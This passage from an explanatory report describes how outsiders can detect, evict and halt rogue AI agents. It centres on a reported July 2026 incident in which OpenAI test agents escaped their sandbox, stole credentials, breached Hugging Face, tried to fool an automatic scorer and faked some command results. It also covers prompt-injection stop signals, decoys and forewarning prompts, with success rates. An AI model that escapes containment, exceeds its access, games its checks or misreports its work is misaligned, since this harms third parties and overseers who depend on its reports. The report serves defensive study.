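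Despite these pressures, METR publicly criticised Anthropic in the same month. METR (2026) reviewed the company's assessment of the risks from AI that speeds up AI research, and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which a tester who could only query the AI would not have seen. The survey had a small sample, and METR thought its questions provided little evidence about the risk.

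The arrangement appears to be lasting. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, and 15 evaluations of individual models since 2023. METR carried out twelve of these in partnership with developers. The other three, which had no company involvement, all tested Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free access and computing credits from the companies. It has also published a short investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, which it says covers what they did, how they reasoned and how they worked together.

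All of this requires a known developer that is willing to help. A customer might secure better access in its contract, and some regulators can legally require it. A company that finds an unidentified agent in its network has no developer to ask, so it must start with what it can do on its own machines.

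## Keeping an outside AI agent out of one's own systems

A company decides which programs run on its own network, what each account may do and which connections the machines accept. An intruding agent needs some of these permissions to act, so the company can shut it out by revoking them.

Defending against an AI intruder takes much the same steps as defending against a human one. The defender first has to detect that something is wrong, usually from logs, which are the records that machines keep of logins, commands and connections. The next step is to reconstruct what the intruder did, so that the defender knows what to remove. To evict the intruder, the defender ends its programs and rebuilds the machines they altered. The defender also has to replace credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, since an intruder with copies can log in again. Finally, the defender fixes the weakness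 that let the intruder in and tries to find where the attack came from. These steps overlap, and the defender often has to cut the intruder off before understanding what happened.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a company defending its systems against outside AI agents. Hugging Face and the agents' developer have both published detailed accounts, and outside researchers have examined part of the developer's records.

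### From a test to a break-in

In early July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, took most of the actions in the incident that followed. OpenAI ran both models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability, in environments cut off from the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes much of the agents' behaviour to impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

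The agents could still reach a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not intended, and they found a previously unknown flaw in it that let them reach the internet. There they collected credentials that people had accidentally made public. They took over a code-testing application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone, and used it as a base. They also kept stolen data and tools in someone's storage account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Neither Modal's platform nor Organization 1's seems to have been at fault.

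The agents entered Hugging Face by uploading specially built datasets that made its processing software disclose secrets and later run the agents' commands. They ran code on 41 workers, the units that process uploaded datasets. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of these joined the attack.

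For most of July, neither company knew what was happening at the other:

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 8–10 | Agents look for ways in | Agents reach the internet; nobody at OpenAI notices |
| July 11–12 | Agents take over workers, then clusters | Many of the agents stop running on July 12 |
| July 13 | Cuts off the agents | Still unaware of the attack |
| July 16–17 | Discloses an attack by an unknown AI | Asks whether the attack affects its own data |
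| July 19 | Continues its investigation | Receives an alert and starts to stop the tests |
| July 20–21 | Confirms that the evidence matches | Recognises its own agents and says so publicly |
| July 25 | | Ends all training and use of the main model |

### Detection over a weekend

AI helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise in its security records, and several warnings together revealed the compromise.

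That did not bring a person to the problem fast enough. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and two commentaries on it differ about what went wrong. In *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze blames a failure to connect the separate warnings during the attack. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the system did connect them but neither raised the alert's priority nor paged the staff on call. Both agree that the alert never received the priority it deserved.

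The delay mattered because the agents worked so fast. According to OpenAI, they first ran a command on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07 UTC on Saturday, July 11. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, about 46 hours later. Even if a team had opened the alert on Sunday morning, the agents would already have had administrative access. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

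### Reading the evidence with AI

The record of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face used AI agents to put them in order, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

Much of Hugging Face's evidence came from outside its own systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it recovered logs from the agents' base on the outside machine during a "counter-intervention", then matched them against its own records. Hugging Face does not explain in that passage how it got into a machine that belonged to somebody else. Without those logs it would probably have understood much less, and another victim cannot count on getting similar ones.

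The agents had also disguised much of their data by encoding it. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the analysts found the rest after working out the encoding. A company that stopped at the plain search would have missed most of the stolen credentials it needed to replace.

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, through their providers' services. Hatagale and noze both identify the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because an investigator has to submit real attack commands and hostile code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that The Stack traces to the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. This also kept the attack data, and the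 credentials in it, inside the company.

The attacking agents were therefore working with reduced safeguards, while the defenders faced full ones. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. It does not conclude that providers should remove their safeguards. The advice is good for companies that can follow it, but Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, and it had the staff and hardware to change course within days. A small firm probably has neither. Small firms might benefit more if providers verified security teams in advance and relaxed the safeguards for them, although anyone who stole a verified account would gain the same privileges.

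The episode also complicates the case against publishing weights. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, no provider could stop Hugging Face from using one when it needed one.

### Eviction, and what ended the attack on July 13

Ending their programs would not have removed the agents. According to Hatagale, they had full control of eleven machines and had arranged for deleted programs to come back, so the defenders had to rebuild machines. Blocking a single line of communication would not have helped much either. The agents passed commands and results through more than a hundred temporary addresses on a public web service, through text-sharing sites, and through public datasets on Hugging Face itself. They never set up a server of their own. noze points out that traffic to the services they used doesn't set off reputation-based alarms, because those services have excellent reputations.

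The credentials were harder to deal with. The agents had taken keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, source code, messaging system and private network, and had posted some of them on a message board that Hugging Face could not see. They had also copied a signing key, which let them make their own valid identity tokens. Cancelling stolen tokens doesn't stop an intruder that can make new ones, so the defender also has to replace the signing key.

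On July 19, agents in OpenAI's own systems found a stolen signing key that earlier agents, running a different model, had left in shared storage, and used it to regain administrator access. The agents had not needed to keep a hidden program running in the meantime.

Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and fixed the flaws in its dataset processing. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters.

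There is good evidence that Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself. In noze's account, the last action came after the security team had cut network access. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' transcripts, also found that the agents lost access to Hugging Face at that time. OpenAI can't have ended it deliberately, because it did not yet know about the attack.

But the attack was already shrinking by then. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from July 11, 3,892 from July 12 and 1,130 from July 13. A large fraction of the agents stopped running at about the same moment early on July 12, including every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. They do not know why. The agents were also failing to find what they were looking for.

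The remaining agents were still dangerous. Shortly before 1:00 UTC on July 13, about 13 hours before their last recorded action, they were downloading private source code through Hugging Face's private network. Cutting them off therefore prevented further losses, but it doesn't show how the company would have done if all 700 agents and their coordinators had still been active.

OpenAI was still running its tests six days later, but it told the investigators that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. That suggests the eviction kept the agents out, though this was not a hard test of the eviction because many of the agents that had led the attack were gone.

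### What only OpenAI could do

OpenAI had full inside access the whole time, and several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrative control of the package service. It took the service offline, revoked credentials and fixed the flaw. This closed one way out, but when OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, it was still running agents that would look for another. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

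The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, for unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI began stopping the active tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of one of the underlying servers.

After that, OpenAI could do things that no victim can. Within hours it removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. It blocked the test from starting anywhere in the company and initially cut all outbound connections from the research jobs. By July 23 it had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. On July 25 it ended all training and inference (the running of a trained model) for the main model and for others derived from it.

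Hugging Face had shut the agents out of one company, while OpenAI's measures stopped them everywhere, whatever they were attacking. Yet even OpenAI, the developer, struggled to find everything it was running. On July 29 it discovered and shut down one more version from the same family. According to its report, a tool for halting a given kind of test across the whole company was still in development.

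A developer can also monitor what an outsider cannot see, such as its agents' reasoning. OpenAI now has an automated monitor that does this, and OpenAI calculates that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But the earlier warnings did reach people at OpenAI, who did not treat them as grounds for stopping, so OpenAI has also changed its procedure. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

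The account of the shutdown relies on OpenAI's own statements. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with the company not to assess its safeguards or its response, and their review covered events only up to July 13.

### How the two investigations met

OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19 because of its own alert, not because of Hugging Face's disclosure. It had not yet connected its agents with the attack. It had already been in touch with Hugging Face about the disclosure, but as a customer worried about whether its data was safe. OpenAI dates this contact to July 17. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

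On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' storage account at Organization 1 and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Any one of these matches might have had another explanation, but together they left little doubt that the agents were the intruder.

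The work of the victim, Hugging Face, therefore helped the developer, OpenAI, understand what its agents had done. OpenAI knew that the agents had broken into its own systems and held another company's credentials. Hugging Face could tell OpenAI that an intruder had used those credentials in a real attack.

The companies might have made the connection sooner. The notice of July 16 described the attack in general terms and gave no account names or addresses that a developer could look up in its records. If Hugging Face had found those details by July 17 and compared them with OpenAI's, OpenAI might have recognised its agents before they took over more of its systems on July 19. The attacker may read any details a victim publishes, so the victim could instead send them privately to the few companies whose models might be capable of the attack.

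OpenAI's records also showed that Hugging Face had misunderstood the intruder. On July 16, Hugging Face thought the agents might be using either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an unrestricted open-weight model. The main model was an experimental one that OpenAI had never released. Hugging Face later inferred that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

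The developer's records also call for some caution because agents had faked the results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators noticed were small tests.

Mistakes about the source can also harm bystanders. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face had to correct its account of the third parties on July 30. ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test, and an unknown third party had set up the application that the agents used as their base. A victim that wants to retaliate or sue should be slow to act on its first reconstruction of events.

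Hugging Face learned the source of the attack within days because the developer, OpenAI, investigated and came forward. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police. Schneier has asked why OpenAI does not face charges under American computer-crime law, but a developer that expected charges might be less willing to come forward. Other cases may take much longer to become public. According to Security Arsenal (2026), a security company's blog, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside companies' systems in January, and Anthropic disclosed this in September.

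### Whether ordinary security would have been enough

Many security specialists see nothing new in how the agents got through Hugging Face's defences. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company as writing that a capable human could have found and used the same weaknesses. The company lists unsafe handling of datasets, overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid for too long. According to noze, one of the worst failures involved a single shared account that had full control of several clusters because of an old configuration error.

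Hatagale argues that the agents succeeded where standard controls were missing and that the damage stopped where those controls were in place. On this view, the defender should check whether the account making a request has explicit permission for it. The defender need not know what a model intends, or even whether the intruder is a model, because a server that requires this permission will refuse an agent without it just as it refuses a person.

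People who think agents change the problem point to their number and speed. Fortune (2026) notes that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed. Hatagale counts only 56, about 0.3%, that carried data out. A human intruder who failed that often would probably give up or get caught. The agents kept trying other routes and returning to earlier ones, and the defenders had to find the few successful steps among thousands of failures.

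The formula for rare events from the previous section shows how repeated attempts raise the chance of a break-in. Suppose that each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way in. The chance of at least one success is then about 2% after 200 independent attempts and about 83% after 17,600. The agents' attempts were not independent, but that probably made matters worse for the defender, because an agent that found a working method could post it for hundreds of others to use.

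Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of defence. If an account has no permission to read a file and the server enforces this correctly, an agent using that account cannot read the file, however many times it tries. Many other defences only make success unlikely or slow. A company may rely on nobody noticing an obscure mistake, on staff having until Monday to answer an alert, or on a filter that judges each command separately. These defences are much weaker against hundreds of tireless agents that share what they find.

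Ordinary measures, properly applied, would probably have stopped this attack on Hugging Face. Applying them everywhere, without forgetting a single account, is harder, and the agents needed to find only a few gaps. Even a careful company can't remove a flaw that nobody knows about, and OpenAI's agents found more than one such flaw in the service that stood between them and the internet. OpenAI concludes that basic measures matter as much as ever, but that a company should make an intruder defeat several independent controls rather than rely on any one. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and it recommends that companies continually attack their own systems with AI to find gaps before intruders do.

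Hugging Face was also fortunate in what the agents were trying to do. The only customer content they accessed was in five datasets that appear to relate to the tests. According to Hatagale, the agents sent every destructive command to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. An intruder that wanted to destroy data or demand a ransom would have had the same 46 hours to do so.

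Human criminals already use agents in this way. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a separate break-in in which a person set the aims and AI agents carried them out. The operation took about ten hours, whereas CraftedSignal (2026) puts the usual time for a team of human testers at about two weeks. The attackers used the victim's own cloud AI services to continue the operation, which saved them money and made their traffic look normal. This gave the victim some control that Hugging Face never had, because a company that finds an intruder's agents running on its own AI account can cancel the account's keys and cut them off from the model.

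## Halting an agent through the text it reads

Besides blocking an agent's connections and cancelling its keys, an outsider can try to change what the agent decides to do, because an agent reads the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent that opens a web page reads what the site's owner wrote, and an agent that tries a password reads whatever the server sends back.

Anyone whose systems an agent visits can send it text without knowing which model it uses or who runs it. The agent's operator can limit what text it reads but can't block all of it, since an agent that ignored every reply could not tell whether a password had worked. Criminals use such text for prompt injection, for example to make somebody's assistant leak private data. Since 2024, researchers have tried to use such text against harmful agents.

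### Mantis

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes an early defence of this kind, a program called Mantis that runs on the machine it protects. Mantis is designed for a defender who knows neither the attacker's model nor the flaws in the machine's real services.

Mantis first sets up decoys, which are fake services with obvious weaknesses. One is a file server that accepts anonymous logins. Another is a login page showing a database error, which suggests that a visitor could get in by typing database commands into the form. These weaknesses are common in hacking competitions, and models learn much of their hacking knowledge from public material on those competitions, so an agent is likely to try the decoys early.

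The defense injects its text only after the agent breaks into a decoy. This keeps the text away from ordinary users, since a visitor that exploits a fake service almost certainly means harm. Pasquini and colleagues also found that agents were easier to redirect once they had made some progress with a break-in.

The decoy then hides an instruction in its reply, where the model reads it but a person looking at the screen does not see it. In the milder version, the instruction leads the agent into a tarpit, a loop of pointless actions. The decoy gives the model as much text as possible to process in each round, which wastes the attacker's time and money. In the aggressive version, the instruction makes the agent open a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. This counter-attack may itself be illegal.

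Pasquini and colleagues counted Mantis as successful only when both the attack failed and the sabotage worked. By that measure, it succeeded more than 95% of the time against agents using GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Decoys that give no instructions

Those models are now two years old, and developers have since trained newer ones to reject injected text. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fixed injections used in early research had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Mantis would probably do much worse against today's best models.

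*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes traps that need no prompt injection. Fake services give an agent a credential only after it completes what looks like routine paperwork, such as naming the model it uses or writing a short record of the change it is making. A defender can use the answers and the writing style to pick the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time. Agents instructed to give a false name still left useful clues in their writing. The method helps with attribution but does not halt the agent.

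Other decoys are meant to keep the agent away from anything real. *Optional Traps* (2026) uses fake files and a canary credential, a false key that raises an alarm when used. It avoids injected text so that the defence doesn't depend on how a particular model treats instructions. The decoys in *AgentSnare* (2026) adapt to what the agent has already seen and done. In its tests, four attacking models each had three tries at each of 15 vulnerable web applications, with no confirmed break-in to a real application.

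In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) added a router that sends every later request from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the site. Even a working attack then damages only the copy. Real break-ins by an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 26 to 5 out of 40 tasks.

These results are probably much better than injected text would achieve against the same models, but an agent can learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI security tester called Rouxii that identified openly available decoy systems in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and in 19% without the list. An agent trapped in a copy of one site can also attack another site later, so an outsider who wants to stop it needs a signal that it will obey.

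### How often a signal stops an agent

Lee and colleagues built KILLBENCH to measure how often a message on a web page stops an agent that is already carrying out a harmful task. Its 550 harmful prompts cover eight scenarios. Five of these (bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation) come from SafeArena, an existing set of tests. The other three are collecting personal data, writing divisive content and scanning a website for weaknesses. Lee and colleagues reworded each request in ten ways known to get past a model's refusals, such as role-play, because otherwise too many agents would have refused before reading the message.

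The tests covered four kinds of agent. The default agent reads only text, while a multimodal one also sees images. A third, here called the forewarned agent, has a system prompt that tells it to ignore any signal to halt. Each of these three ran on four models: Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The fourth kind used a version of Qwen 3.5 altered to remove its refusals, for a total of 13 combinations of agent and model.

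Each agent met one of four signals on the second page it visited:

- The injected command imitates a message from the system running the agent and orders it to stop.
- The legal notice cites real computer-crime laws and forbids automated access.
- The optimised suffix is a string of apparent nonsense, which a program found by following the gradients of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B.
- AutoGuard is a message that other AI models wrote. They produced 100 candidates that had each stopped at least one agent, and a search procedure chose the one that worked best across many prompts and models.

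An agent might refuse the task before reaching the signal, and Lee and colleagues call the share that do so the immediate stop rate, or ISR. It might stop as soon as it reads the signal, before doing any harm, and that share is the kill-switch rate, or KSR. The remaining agents stop partway through or never stop. A model that refuses many tasks on its own leaves fewer for the signal to stop, so the main measure counts only the attempts that got as far as the signal:

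conditional halt rate = KSR / (1 − ISR)

For example, the default agent with GPT-5.2 refused 25.09% of the tasks unprompted, and the injected command stopped it in another 72.38%. The conditional halt rate is 72.38 / (100 − 25.09), or about 96.6%. Averaged over the models, the rates were:

| Signal | Default | Forewarned | Multimodal | Uncensored | Mean of 13 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
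| AutoGuard | 57% | 16% | 70% | 39% | 47.1% |
| Injected command | 63% | 8% | 71% | 36% | 46.3% |
| Legal notice | 30% | 7% | 37% | 0.2% | 22.6% |
| Optimised suffix | 5% | 3% | 4% | 0% | 3.7% |

AutoGuard achieved the highest stop rate, 98.1%, against the multimodal agent with Grok 4.3, so in some cases an outsider can stop an agent almost every time. But the rate depends heavily on which model the agent uses, and the outsider usually doesn't know that. Averaged over all the signals, GPT-5.2 stopped 46.2% of the time and Gemma 4 only 8.9%.

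AutoGuard's lead over the handwritten injected command is tiny and may be partly due to the choice of scenarios. The search that produced AutoGuard used only the three scenarios that Lee and colleagues had added. In the scenarios on bias, cybercrime, harassment and illegal activity, the handwritten command stopped the default agent more often, on average, with all four models. With Gemma 4, it stopped the agent 38.5% of the time, compared with 5% for AutoGuard. AutoGuard has a clearer advantage against forewarned agents.

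An outside party can't optimise a suffix to stop an unknown agent, because this requires the gradients of the agent's model. Even when the gradients were available, the optimised suffix stopped at most 15% of attempts by the model used to create it.

The uncensored agent never refused a task on its own and almost completely ignored the legal notice, yet AutoGuard and the injected command each stopped it more than a third of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the alteration removed the model's tendency to refuse users but not its tendency to obey text that looks like a message from a developer. If so, an outsider can still sometimes stop an agent whose safety training has been removed.

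Forewarning an agent is more effective and takes the operator only a few lines in the system prompt. It cut AutoGuard's average from 57% to 16% and the injected command's from 63% to 8%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for an agent whose operator means harm and has heard of these signals. Agents that work together might also forewarn one another, as those that attacked Hugging Face could have done on their message board. KILLBENCH tested agents one at a time, so the size of this effect is unknown.

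Some of the GPT-5.2 stops that Lee and colleagues credit to a signal might have happened without one. With no signal on the page, the model completed only 37.8% of the harmful tasks, so it must have stopped on its own in about 62%, but in the tests with signals, they put its unprompted refusals at roughly 19% to 32%. However, when the default agent stopped after reading the injected command or AutoGuard, it cited the signal in its written reasoning at least 90% of the time. Each figure comes from a single run. All the agents were browsing websites, so the rates may not carry over to an agent that is running commands on a server.

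### The cost to harmless agents

A website that stops every agent also stops those customers send to book a table or compare prices. Lee and colleagues measured this by having an agent with GPT-5.2 attempt 250 harmless tasks. The agent completed 78.66% of them with no signal present, 22.00% with AutoGuard, 1.60% with the legal notice and 0.80% with the injected command.

To compare the signals, they divide the loss in harmless work by the share of harmful tasks that the signal stopped. AutoGuard stopped 49.96% of the harmful tasks given to GPT-5.2, averaged over three kinds of agent, so its cost is

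(78.66 − 22.00) / 49.96 = 1.13

For each percentage point of harmful tasks stopped, 1.13 percentage points of harmless tasks were thus stopped too. This ratio was 1.47 for the injected command and 2.42 for the legal notice. The optimised suffix left 48.39% of harmless tasks intact, the largest share, but it stopped so few harmful tasks that its ratio was the highest, at 4.95.

No signal spared harmless agents, because every agent that visits a page reads the same fixed text. The injected command orders any agent to stop, and the legal notice forbids all automated visitors. AutoGuard's text also covers requests on any topic, and the search that selected it rewarded stopping harmful agents without penalising stopping harmless ones. Lee and colleagues think AutoGuard did better because it leads the model to judge its task illegitimate, which is easier when the task really is. A selective signal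 would have to make stopping depend on the agent's task, which is available to the agent but not to the website. Lee and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

The ratio of 1.13 also makes AutoGuard look better than it would be on most websites, where harmless agents probably far outnumber harmful ones. If 100,000 agents visited a site and 100 of them were harmful, AutoGuard would stop about 50 of the harmful agents and ruin the work of about 56,600 harmless ones, at the rates measured for GPT-5.2.

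Lee and colleagues suggest placing the signal only where an agent could do serious damage, such as payment pages, account settings or pages where users export data in bulk. Mantis offers a better filter for intruders, because an agent sees the injected text only after breaking into a decoy. KILLBENCH did not test signals behind such a trigger. The trigger would not stop an agent that does harm through a site's ordinary functions, such as by posting misinformation, because that agent doesn't need to break into anything.

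### Delivery and compliance

A signal can fail because it never reaches the model, which is a failure of delivery, or because the model reads it and carries on, which is a failure of compliance. Lee and colleagues guaranteed delivery so that they could measure compliance alone, so every figure from KILLBENCH applies only when the agent reads the signal.

An agent may never open the page that holds the signal. Its software may cut the signal when shortening long pages for the model, or the agent may work from screenshots, which leave out text hidden from human visitors. An operator who knew the wording of a common signal could also have the software delete that text.

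The chance of stopping an agent is the chance that it reads the signal multiplied by the chance that it then obeys. Nobody has measured how often agents read such signals on real websites, but if, for illustration, 60% of harmful agents read the signal and 47.1% of those obey it, the signal stops about 28% of them (0.60 × 0.471). If the agents are forewarned and obey at AutoGuard's average rate of 16.4%, the signal stops about 10%.

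A 28% chance of stopping an agent might be useful to a defender facing only one, particularly because the signal takes almost no effort to post. At that rate, about 500 of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would have kept running. The operator can also restart a stopped agent on the same task.

### Training against injected text

Developers want their agents to ignore instructions from strangers, because an assistant that obeys every web page is dangerous to its owner. The more they succeed, the fewer agents will obey a stop signal from a defender, who is also a stranger to them.

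Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, injections failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that in the spring, injections still hijacked a browser agent using Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time before safeguards were applied.

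The system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July, shows a large improvement in resistance to injections. The Decoder reports that none succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report success rates below 1% against recent Gemini models and some Claude models when researchers reuse attacks people devised in a Gray Swan competition.

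Some of this protection comes from software around the model. In Anthropic's browser tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. A criminal who runs the model through other software may lack those safeguards, so the rates for the model alone are probably the better guide for a defender.

Attackers also get more chances than defenders. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack in another Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. A criminal can send 100 poisoned emails and profit from one success, but a defender may get only one or two chances before the agent does harm, so the low rates for single attempts matter more to the defender.

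These tests may still underestimate how often a model would obey a signal to stop. Most injection tests ask for something harmful, which a model may refuse because it recognises the harm, whereas stopping work is usually harmless. To rule out refusals based on harm, Kurakin and colleagues asked models to take harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. Automated attackers that adjusted their wording could still reliably make the models obey, including models that had seemed robust in public tests, and stronger attackers succeeded more often.

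This gives defenders only limited encouragement. The automated attackers could try many versions on the target and see how each one scored, whereas a website usually can't test signals on the agent attacking it. A defender could prepare signals in advance for the most popular models, but would have to retest them with each new release. KILLBENCH also included no Claude or Gemini models, so its halt rates are probably too high for the models that resist injection best.

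Halting an agent through text may work better on open-weight models, but the evidence is mixed. Kurakin and colleagues found that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash had remarkably little resistance to injection despite their strong general abilities. But Gemma 4, which is also open-weight, stopped least often in KILLBENCH. Weak resistance to a tailored attack evidently doesn't mean that a model will stop at a fixed signal, and whoever holds the weights can train the model to resist. Even an unreliable outside signal would still be valuable, because no provider can switch off a downloaded copy.

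It would be better to give agents a way to tell a legitimate order to stop from a forged one than to make them more obedient to the text they read. More obedient agents would leave customers more exposed to prompt injection, which OpenAI has acknowledged may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### A signal that agents are built to honour

Lee and colleagues accept that injected signals are a stopgap. They propose a shared protocol with an authenticated channel, through which a website would state machine-readable limits that agents must honour. An agent could then obey an order from the site's owner and ignore the same words in a stranger's comment on the page. Developers could keep training models to resist prompt injection without also training them to ignore websites that tell them to stop.

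Many parties would have to adopt the protocol. Websites would have to publish their limits, perhaps with help from the companies that deliver their pages. Agent software makers would have to check for these limits before each action, and model developers would have to train their models not to look for ways around them. Operators would have to leave the checks switched on. The protocol would also need a reliable way to prove who speaks for a website, and perhaps a scheme for identifying agents.

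The most reliable place to enforce a stop would be the program that runs the agent, because the model cannot act without it. If the program ended the task when it received a valid order, the stop would work even if the model was not inclined to comply. Operators would in effect be giving outsiders limited use of an internal kill switch.

A criminal operator would use software without the feature, and a runaway copy might have no operator to install it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a protocol would not by itself remove the large differences between models or the effect of forewarning. A protocol is better suited to accidents, in which a law-abiding company's agent goes somewhere it should not. Even then, the software would have to cover everything the agent does. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting flaws and running their own commands, and a check built only into a browsing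 tool would have missed them.

The protocol would also have to limit what an order can do. A website has a good claim to make an agent leave its pages, but a much weaker one to end the agent's work elsewhere. If any site could halt an agent entirely, a shop could shut down the price-comparison agents that send customers to its rivals, and operators would have a strong reason to disable the halting feature.

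## Cutting off the servers, accounts and money an AI depends on

An agent that ignores every signal to stop still needs a machine to run on and a network connection, and it usually needs accounts and money too. Someone else supplies each of these and can stop supplying it, often without knowing which model the agent uses. An outside party has to identify the supplier and get it to act.

### What a running AI needs from others

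| What the AI needs | Who can withdraw it | How the AI might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Output from a hosted model | The model's provider | Another account, a reseller, or its own copy of an open-weight model |
| Computing power | The cloud company, or the owner of a hijacked machine | Other rented or hijacked machines |
| A network address | The hosting company or internet service provider | A relay through somebody else's machine |
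| A domain name | The company that sold the name, or the registry that runs its ending, such as .com | Another name, or none |
| Accounts for email, code and storage | The service that issued them | New, bought or stolen accounts |
| Money | Banks, card companies, currency exchanges, and issuers of some digital currencies | A currency with no issuer, or theft of what it would have bought |

How easily a supplier can cut off an agent depends mainly on whether the agent has its own copy of its weights. An agent that rents its model stops working when the provider closes the account. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that automated checks and staff investigations had found breaking its rules on cyber misuse. A provider can see what its customers ask for, so it may catch misuse that no victim has reported. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse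 of AI* (2026), the company also shares intelligence with the authorities and other firms when it thinks this is appropriate.

A banned customer can open another account or buy access through a reseller, and an agent can steal access to somebody else's model. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reports on a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. An agent that uses a model hosted elsewhere has little to copy when it moves to another machine, because its instructions, memory and program take up far less space than model weights.

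No model provider can cut off an agent that has its own weights, but such an agent needs much more from its host. An A100 is a data-centre chip that can run a small but capable open-weight model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put the price of renting one at $1 to $2 an hour. Running one copy for a year would therefore cost about $8,800 to $17,500.

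The largest models cost far more to run. A model with 5 terabytes of weights would need at least eight machines, each with eight H100 chips. Renting the machines would cost $1.4 million to $2.2 million a year at the prices Air and colleagues give for those chips. The machines could serve many agents at once, so a supplier that shut them down would stop all of those agents.

### How a takedown works

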